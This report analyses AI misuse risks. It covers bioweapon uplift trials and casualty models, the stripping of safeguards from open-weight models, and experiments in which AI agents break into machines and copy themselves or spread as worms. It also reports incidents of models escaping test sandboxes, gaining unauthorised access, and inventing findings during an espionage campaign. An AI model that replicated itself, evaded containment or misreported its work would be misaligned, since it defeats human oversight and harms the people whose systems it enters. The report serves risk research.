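The largest public trial of how much AI helps people with hands-on laboratory work took place in summer 2025. Active Site, a non-profit group, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt, without instruction, five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

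The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI had an effect. With nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and its results are statistically compatible with anything between AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and AI multiplying it by 2.6.

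Other measures favoured AI slightly. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The range around that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success. They added the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

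*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study of computer-based tasks, had a very different result. It compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The absolute gain may be smaller than the ratio suggests, since a rise from 5% to about 21% fits it as well as a rise from 20% to about 83%. Even so, the effect was clear, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87 for the ratio.

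The two results are compatible. AI can do much of the thinking in a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer, but it couldn't handle the equipment for Active Site's volunteers, who rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models explained some procedures well, but for another task they often gave wrong specifics that a novice could not easily catch. On the computer tasks, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so an agent that does such work without waiting for a novice to ask the right question might provide more uplift than a chatbot does.

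Developers have taken precautions without waiting for proof of uplift. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That July, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By October 2026, developers were treating a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern in reports on their models, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Such a classification means that a company can't rule out a risk, not that it has measured one. The Active Site result doesn't refute these classifications, because models have advanced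 since mid-2025.

### From uplift to deaths: a worked model

A trial result says nothing by itself about how many people might die. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to make the conversion for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti wrote it for GovAI, a non-profit research group, and later helped to run the Active Site trial. His model is a more detailed version of the simple formula for expected harm:

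expected deaths per year = people × share able to make a virus × share not caught or stopped × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in the epidemic

He drew the inputs from past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. He then asked what would change if AI passed two thresholds. The first is coaching laboratory work well enough to enable an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is coaching operations well enough to help people produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The table shows his central estimates. Where a cell has three figures, they refer to biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and others.

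| Factor | Baseline | With both AI coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Unchanged |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share whom someone would catch or stop | 67%; 33%; 33% | Unchanged |
| **People who could do it, in total** | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
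| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
| **Chance of such an epidemic per year** | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Unchanged |
| **Expected deaths per year** | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The totals in bold are Righetti's own figures, and the rounded inputs don't multiply out to them exactly. He assumes that one attack in five becomes an epidemic, so his probabilities imply roughly one attack with an engineered virus every 130 years at baseline and one every 19 years with the AI coaches. The expected toll is an average over many years with no deaths and a rare year with millions.

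AI changes the result most by improving laboratory skill. The number of capable people rises 11-fold, and nearly all of the increase must come from people other than the biologists, who number only 150,000. The annual probability rises less, about sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less likely to try than the biologists. If AI raised the graduates' success rate by 2 percentage points instead of 10, and its help to everyone else shrank in proportion, most of the added risk would disappear. Active Site tested something close to laboratory skill and found no increase with mid-2025 models, though a trial with newer models could find one.

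The most uncertain parts of the model are the number of deaths in an epidemic and the number of qualified people who would try to start one. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. Nobody has good data on how many people would try, and a few cases more or less would change that estimate a lot. With both AI coaches, his 90% range for the annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.15% to about 13%. A government that believed the low end would treat the problem as remote, but one that believed the high end should expect such an epidemic within about eight years.

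Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they had seen Righetti's reasoning and had the same thin evidence. All these figures leave out new countermeasures. In a worse scenario, where AI also helps to identify dangerous new viruses, Righetti's estimate reaches 50,000 deaths a year.

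These numbers help to weigh Brobst's complaint. If conventional terrorism killed 8,000 people a year and AI made it 25% deadlier, AI would add 2,000 deaths a year. The two AI coaches would add 12,000 expected deaths by Righetti's estimate and 6,000 by his reviewers'. Both estimates for biology are higher, but they assume that AI has already passed both thresholds, whereas terrorists are using chatbots for conventional attacks today.

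### Hands-on skill and materials

Sceptics of AI-enabled weapons often say that information was never the main obstacle. Making a weapon is partly a craft learnt through practice, and Aum Shinrikyo was hampered by its lack of hands-on experience even though it had scientists and money. The Active Site trial is good evidence for this view. The trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because the volunteers were given a fully equipped laboratory and supplies. An attacker would have to obtain these without drawing attention, even if a chatbot explained what to buy.

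However, AI may be able to teach some of the practical skills. In the trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than the others and needed fewer attempts. 60% of them photographed their work and asked the AI what had gone wrong. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, while an attacker could spend two years learning with AI's help.

Many attackers would already have some training and so need less help. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that increasingly do parts of the design work on their own and let expert users test far more designs than before. In early examples, AI plans the experiments and people do the physical work. Righetti assumes AI coaching would double the share of trained biologists who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%. The Active Site trial tested only novices, so it can't confirm or refute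 this assumption.

GovAI thinks it may become possible to automate laboratory work, which might eventually remove the need for skilled people. But the owner of an automated laboratory can ask who the customer is and what the order is for. An attacker would then need access to an automated laboratory rather than skill. That could be an improvement, because a company can check an order much more easily than the police can detect laboratory skills.

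Materials limit some attackers more than others, depending on the weapon and the attacker's situation. Boko Haram already has weapons, territory and experienced fighters, so advice may be what it lacks. A lone nihilist in a city has none of those things, and the same advice may leave him with a detailed plan he can't carry out. Lack of skill seems likely to weaken as a barrier sooner than lack of materials, because AI can teach and take over some of the work. Materials should stay hard to get for longer, at least where sellers are careful about what they sell and to whom.

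### Why open-weight models weaken the safeguards

An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids the refusals and account suspensions that GAO's auditors had to work around. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer also can't recall such a model once it is public. A developer that discovers a dangerous weakness in a closed model can fix it for every user that day, but the old version of an open-weight model stays in circulation.

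Tech Against Terrorism's tests show that people can remove almost all of a model's safeguards. Kitson reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 in its standard form and about 3 after someone had removed its tendency to refuse. In the pilot, two models without their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. An attacker doesn't have to remove the safeguards himself. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 collections of model files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and found a growing number of models that people had modified to bypass safeguards. A year later, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 collections there that advertised models without censorship or security measures.

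Most people who download these models are presumably not terrorists. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that extremist organisations were using stripped models, although private use on a personal computer would leave little evidence. The groups whose habits researchers know best, such as Boko Haram, mostly used ordinary commercial chatbots. If commercial safeguards improve, these groups may switch to stripped models.

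How much capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues, estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly, and by July 2025 Özcan and colleagues were describing open-weight models that caught up within a few months. An update to R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had brought it close to the best closed models again, though Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations.

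These comparisons do not measure help with a terrorist attack, and the gap between open-weight and closed models could be larger or smaller in biology. But if open-weight models catch up as quickly in biology, safeguards on a closed model delay attackers' access to a dangerous ability by months rather than years. After that, anyone who can pay for the hardware can get much the same ability without the safeguards. The delay is still useful if others use it to prepare.

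## How AI systems copy themselves, and what tests have shown

Downloading an open-weight model and running it creates a working copy of an AI system. In self-replication, an AI agent does this itself, perhaps on a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. Most of the work is ordinary system administration, such as moving large files and installing software. Agents got much better at this work between 2025 and 2026, but in every published test, at least part of the job was easier than it would be on the open internet.

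### The stages of replication

To copy itself, an AI agent has to get a machine, put its weights on it, start the copy and keep it running. For the process to continue, the copy must do the same.

To use a machine, the agent needs access to run software on it. It can rent one, which takes money and an account with a provider, or break in, which takes a security flaw or a stolen password. To run the model at a useful speed, the machine also needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, preferably on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the size of each. At two bytes each, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks the model to about 14 gigabytes, small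 enough for a good gaming computer, but with some loss of quality.

Moving the weights takes disk space and bandwidth. The largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy was 119 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common in data centres, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. With an open-weight model, the new machine can instead download the weights from a public website. In a few runs, the agent did this without the researchers suggesting it.

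The copy also needs a harness, a prompt and software that runs the model on that hardware. Small mismatches can stop it from starting, or from giving an answer once it has started. Once running, it survives only as long as the machine's owner doesn't notice it or somebody pays the bill. At $1 to $2 an hour, a rented machine costs about $700 to $1,500 a month.

A failure at any stage ends the attempt. If each of the five stages works 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of attempts succeed. At 95% per stage, about three-quarters do. Moderate improvement in each skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in replication, and a system can score well on each skill yet often fail the whole task.

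### The first tests, in 2025

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, separately tested the skills a system needs to copy itself. Its 20 families of tasks covered four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, copying a model onto new machines, and staying on those machines. Models did well at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. One task required an agent to deploy a copy of itself across a network and checked whether the copy could do the same.

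Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. The scoring was generous because it counted one success in ten tries at a task as enough. If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task at least once in ten independent tries, its chance on each try is only about 7%. That low rate may not matter to an attacker who can easily try again, but an agent that must complete several such tasks in a row will usually fail. The institute concluded that the models of the time could not yet manage all the components, and it did not claim that success on every component would guarantee replication from start to finish.

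Pan and colleagues tested the whole task in 2025. They told 32 AI systems to replicate and gave them the access they needed, so the systems did not have to break into anything. Eleven succeeded. Air and colleagues put the success rate of one of these systems, built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, at 70%. In an earlier experiment by Pan's group, replication had mostly meant duplicating a working installation elsewhere on the same computer, which took roughly 30 steps of a kind language models handle well. Such a copy adds little, because switching off the computer stops both it and the original.

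Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight leading models on tasks in a controlled command-line environment. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. By the end of 2025, researchers had good evidence that agents could copy AI systems when people had already given them the access they needed.

### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published what they believe is the first demonstration of an AI model breaking into a machine and copying itself there. They placed an agent on one machine and a website with a single deliberate security flaw on another. They gave the agent the target's address, standard tools, and instructions to break in, find login details and install a complete copy of the model and its harness. The agent had to find the flaw and choose its own methods. A run counted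 as a success if the new copy answered a request.

The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers keep the weights secret, so they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, whose files the researchers had placed on the starting machine. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it installs another company's model. That rate would not carry over to the next round of copying, because the new copy would have Qwen's abilities.

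The table shows how far the agents got, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

| Model controlling the agent | Took full control of the target | Got the weights onto it | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
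| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Claude Opus 4 already broke in every time, so later Claude models improved by getting better at moving the weights and running them. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-5 found the login details in 98% of its runs but never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4, released seven months later, did so in 33%. On these easy targets, at least, the models had more trouble with system administration than with hacking.

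The larger Qwen models' success rate fell most when the agent that had broken in handed over to a second agent, which was supposed to do the copying. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out or to the agent running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. A better harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, might fix both problems without a better model.

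Leaving out refusals makes some models look more dangerous than they were in the test. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs. When refusals count as failures, its success rate was only 15%, and Qwen3.5-122B's was only 7%. For a closed model, the lower rate is a fair guide to the success an ordinary customer might have. It is less informative for an open-weight model, since an attacker can remove the refusals or keep trying. The samples were also small. With 48 runs, the 33% rate for Qwen3.6-27B is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%.

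A worm needs its copies to make further copies. In one experiment, researchers saved a successful copy made by Qwen3.5-122B, set it against a new target, and then did the same with one of its copies. The success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, a three-step chain without retries would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The targets differed, so the decline does not prove that copies get worse with each generation.

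Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain without help between steps. Starting from a rented machine in Canada, it broke into one in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes in total. The researchers had rented all four machines, equipped each with a suitable GPU, planted a different flaw in each of the three targets, and arranged the addresses so that every copy would find the next machine. They stopped the chain in India, although the last copy was working and could have continued. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

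### A worm that devises its own attacks

Traditional computer worms exploit a fixed list of flaws and stop spreading once people patch them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets. The researchers released it in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, which included Linux servers, Windows systems and small internet-connected devices. They had given each machine a common real-world weakness.

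The experiment ran 15 times, for seven days each, with no human help. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent in any run reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five.

The worm doesn't rely on a company's AI service because it uses an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. When it takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs the model there. On weaker machines it installs only the surrounding software, which sends queries to an infected GPU machine. The 20.4 infections are therefore all copies of the worm, but not all of them include a copy of the model. The worm can use the weaker machines only while they can reach at least one infected GPU machine.

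Guan and colleagues think small models, which earlier researchers had dismissed as too weak for this kind of attack, reason well enough but lack specialised knowledge and lose track of long tasks. Their harness supplies the missing information when the model needs it, records discoveries and divides decisions into smaller ones. In the experiments, the worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

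The result shows what an open-weight model can do with a harness built by specialists at several universities, who have withheld its important parts. A terrorist group that downloaded the same model would have to build its own harness or find someone who could. This is a real barrier today, but a weaker one than secret weights would be, because a harness is ordinary software that another capable team could write and then leak or sell.

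### Cheap household devices

Few computers have the GPUs these agents need. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether cheap devices could be used instead. Their team at Anthropic bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so the team split the model across all 15.

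*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model worked, at 0.39 tokens a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 400-word page would take about 23 minutes. If an agent had to write 50,000 tokens to copy itself, each copy would take about a day and a half. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators of this kind to take days to double in number.

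The researchers tested spreading in a separate experiment, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they planted a worm on one of these and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed every step. The researchers call the result an upper bound because the devices let the worm in without a password.

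Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Such notes would let a worm learn from experience without changing its weights.

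Zhou and Freeman demonstrated the two parts of the threat with different models. Gemma 4 ran on the cheap boxes, and the larger GLM-5.2 spread. They predict, based on past progress, that small models will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026, and think that small replicators may be possible soon after. The trend makes this plausible, but a model that matched GLM-5.2 on that test would still have to get past passwords and run fast enough on real devices. Saxton quotes the researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

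A model that fits on one cheap device is still much weaker than the models in the spreading test. Saxton ran a Google model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices to control. It correctly interpreted "about a third" as 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is one hobbyist's trial, but it illustrates why Anthropic's team had to link 15 boxes to run a more capable model.

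### How the tests compare

| Test | What researchers provided | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Separate tasks in 20 families | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 families, with ten tries per task | No run from start to finish |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Access to the place where the copy would go | 11 of 32 systems copied themselves | No break-in |
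| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | The target's address, a planted flaw and a suitable GPU | Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen in 81% | Easy targets without defences |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | A specialised harness and 33 vulnerable machines | The worm spread to 20.4 machines on average in seven days | Only machines with GPUs could run the model |
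| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Eight emulated devices that required no password | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials | Small models could not complete the task |

The percentages can't be read as a single trend, because the tasks became harder as the models improved. The best evidence of progress comes from comparisons on a single task, such as the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months across three Claude models. Air and colleagues also cite the AI Security Institute, whose measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

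### What changes on the open internet

Security specialists doubt that these success rates would hold on real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in offensive security, described the test environments as "soft jelly in many cases" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection and stored login details where few real websites would.

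The researchers reply that hacking ability is advancing separately, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it means that the 33% and 81% figures don't estimate the chance of copying a model onto a real company's server. The break-in looked like the easiest step largely because the researchers had made it easy, and it could be the hardest on a well-defended network.

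A real worm would also have to find its targets, which Air and colleagues expect to be the main bottleneck. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reachable server in 1,000 has a suitable GPU, and that the agent can break into one in 50 of those. It would have to search an average of 50,000 servers to find one usable target. With a 33% success rate after that, it would have to search about 150,000 for each new copy. The agent in the Palisade experiment had to look at only one server. Scanning software can check addresses quickly, so a search on this scale is possible, but the researchers did not test whether an agent could do it.

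Copying a model's weights is also easy to notice. A cybersecurity expert told Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a full language model is not like copying a small worm, and that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues respond that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, which is also where most of the GPUs are. Both points can be right, since a worm might go unnoticed at an AI company but stand out at an insurance firm, which probably has few suitable GPUs anyway.

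An attacker therefore faces a trade-off. A capable model can break into more systems and recover from more mistakes, but it can run on only a small number of expensive machines, many of which have professional administrators. A small model can run on far more devices, including household ones that nobody monitors, but it is slow and makes more errors. Guan and colleagues' worm eases the trade-off by letting weak machines use the model on stronger ones. Further progress in small models would also ease it, so the trend Zhou and Freeman measured may matter more than their findings about TV boxes.

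Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, has criticised the Anthropic work more harshly. According to Nolan, Kurtzer said that the researchers had set the experiment up to succeed and that it still "failed to demonstrate the headline." He objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines needed no password.

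The missing password is a serious limitation because it removes most of the first stage. The instruction to spread is a weaker objection, because a terrorist releasing a worm would give it the same instruction. That objection would be decisive if the experiment were testing whether models tend to spread on their own. Kurtzer is still right about the headline if it suggests that a small model has already completed the whole process on household devices.

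The tests may also underestimate what agents can do. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and didn't train any model for replication, while Guan and colleagues showed how much a specialised harness can add. The experiments up to June also used models that are no longer the strongest. These errors don't cancel out neatly, because a better harness helps with transfers and long tasks but can't make up for a missing GPU.

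Nobody has published a test of how long copies last when people try to remove them. Air and colleagues counted a copy as successful once it answered a request. Guan and colleagues' worm ran for a week, but in a closed network that its makers controlled. The evidence is strongest for moving and starting a model, weaker for getting a real machine, and weakest for keeping that machine.

### Whether it has happened outside a laboratory

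As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system spreading working copies of its own weights across other people's computers. Red Code points out in *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) that the Anthropic research does not demonstrate such a worm in the wild.

The closest known events were accidents during security tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then entered the internal systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet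 access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found no other case of similar or worse severity. This result is good evidence about Anthropic's own records, but those records would not show a worm running an open-weight model on a stolen server in someone else's network. Such a worm could exist for some time before anyone recognised it, so the lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring.

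The incidents weaken one of the sceptics' arguments, since the models got into real organisations that nobody had prepared as targets. But these were closed models, which would have had to take their own weights from their developers to replicate, and neither company reported that happening. Open-weight models don't have to do this because their weights are already public, but in the published replication tests they have broken only into machines that researchers had made vulnerable. An AI worm that carries its own model and spreads widely would need both weights it can copy and the ability to break into real organisations. That combination becomes more likely as open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking.

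## How more copies could mean more harm

Running more copies of an AI agent can increase the harm an attacker does in four ways, although a thousand copies don't automatically do a thousand times as much harm as one. Extra copies allow more attempts at once. They do work that would otherwise require recruits, who expect wages and may talk to the police. They may keep running after the police arrest the attacker. If they spread to stolen computers, their number can grow at almost no cost. The inputs to the calculations below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

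### More attempts at once

If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. With p = 1%, a single attempt almost certainly fails, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance.

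This is a strong reason to fear large numbers of copies, but it assumes that each copy succeeds or fails independently. Suppose that in 90% of cases every copy fails for the same reason, such as a patch that closes the flaw they all rely on or a mistaken belief the model picked up in training. In the other 10% of cases, each copy has an independent 10% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds falls to about 10%, because they all fail nine times out of ten.

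The expected number of successes is one in both examples. With the shared failure, though, there are usually no successes and occasionally about ten. An attacker who needs only one success therefore loses most of the benefit of copying. If each success harms a different target, the average harm stays the same, but it comes in rarer and much larger disasters.

Copies of one model are prone to the same failures because they share the same weights, and usually the same harness and instructions, so they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents began a programming project at the same moment, 18 gave their version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The paper also describes an experiment in which agents bombarded a shared system with requests, although it could handle only a limited number of jobs.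 In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured how independent the errors of a model's copies are. They ran up to 30 copies of each of 13 small open-weight models on standard test questions. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time. If the copies' errors had been independent, at least one of 30 would almost always have been right, but at least one was right on only 54.4% of the problems. Some problems are beyond a model's ability, and the thirtieth copy is about as unlikely to solve them as the first.

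These models were much weaker than today's best, and most had to answer before explaining their reasoning, so the percentages won't apply to a modern agent. The explanation probably still applies, because any model has problems it can't solve.

Even when one copy is right, somebody has to recognise the right answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that choosing the copies' most common answer was hardly better than asking one copy. On problems that called for rough numerical estimates, averaging the copies' answers reduced the error by only about 6%, because the copies shared most of the error. An agent that designs a weapon, unlike one that tries to break into a computer, can't find out at once whether it has succeeded, so a hundred copies may leave the attacker with a hundred designs to test.

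Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, express this redundancy as an effective team size:

effective team size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between copies, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, 30 copies are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more copies never raises that number above two. In the paper's experiments with one small model, 30 copies that read one another's answers had about as much variety as 1.2 independent copies on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on difficult arithmetic. When the copies could not see one another's answers, the arithmetic figure rose to about six.

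An attacker can reduce the correlation by mixing different models. This was the only remedy Bertalanič and Fortuna found that raised the ceiling, but they later found that mixed teams did no better than their strongest member on questions with one right answer.

A simpler remedy is to attack different targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking political activist who used Claude against 42 organisations in spring 2026 and got inside at least 14 of them. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating one successful method with small changes. The same person tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Making many attempts works much better against a large set of unevenly defended targets than against one target with strong defences.

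### Work without recruits

If software did most of the work, a plot that now needs 20 people might need only three. If each person carried a 5% risk of exposing the plot, the invented figure used in the discussion of secrecy, the chance that it stays secret would rise from 36% to 86%. Much of this increase could come from the first capable agent, since one agent can do several specialists' jobs in turn. More copies help when there is more work than one agent can finish in time.

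How much time they save depends on s, the share of the work that cannot be split. Computer scientists call the relationship Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

| Share that cannot be split | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

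If half the work is physical and has to happen in sequence, such as waiting for deliveries and then testing a device, adding copies can at most double the speed. A plot that takes one person with one agent a year would still take at least six months, and ten copies would achieve most of that reduction.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of up to five AI agents that wrote software together. Teams were roughly twice as fast as a single agent when most parts of the task were independent, but barely faster when most parts depended on earlier ones. Even when most parts were independent, teams were slower overall than the law predicts, because it leaves out the time agents spend coordinating.

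Teams of agents can also do worse work than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same amount of computing. Teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, which divides easily, but up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. Mistakes also spread further when no central agent checked the work. An attacker with plenty of computing power could give a team more than a single agent gets, which would help offset the computing used for coordination, but the steps would still have to be done in order.

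The best-known case of AI agents replacing a team is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used copies of Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators pretended to be security testers, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

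Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of AI work, one person could in principle oversee 24 such operations at once.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Humans did an estimated 10–20% of the work. If the group could not divide that work among more people, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to between five and ten times, however many copies it ran. More staff could check more results, but then the group would have to recruit again. Better models should need less checking, so this limit will probably rise.

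That group was professional and well funded, so its campaign is a poor guide to what a few amateurs could do. The activist who attacked 42 organisations is a closer comparison because they worked alone. In another case from Anthropic's September report, criminals stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says a year earlier, campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled operators.

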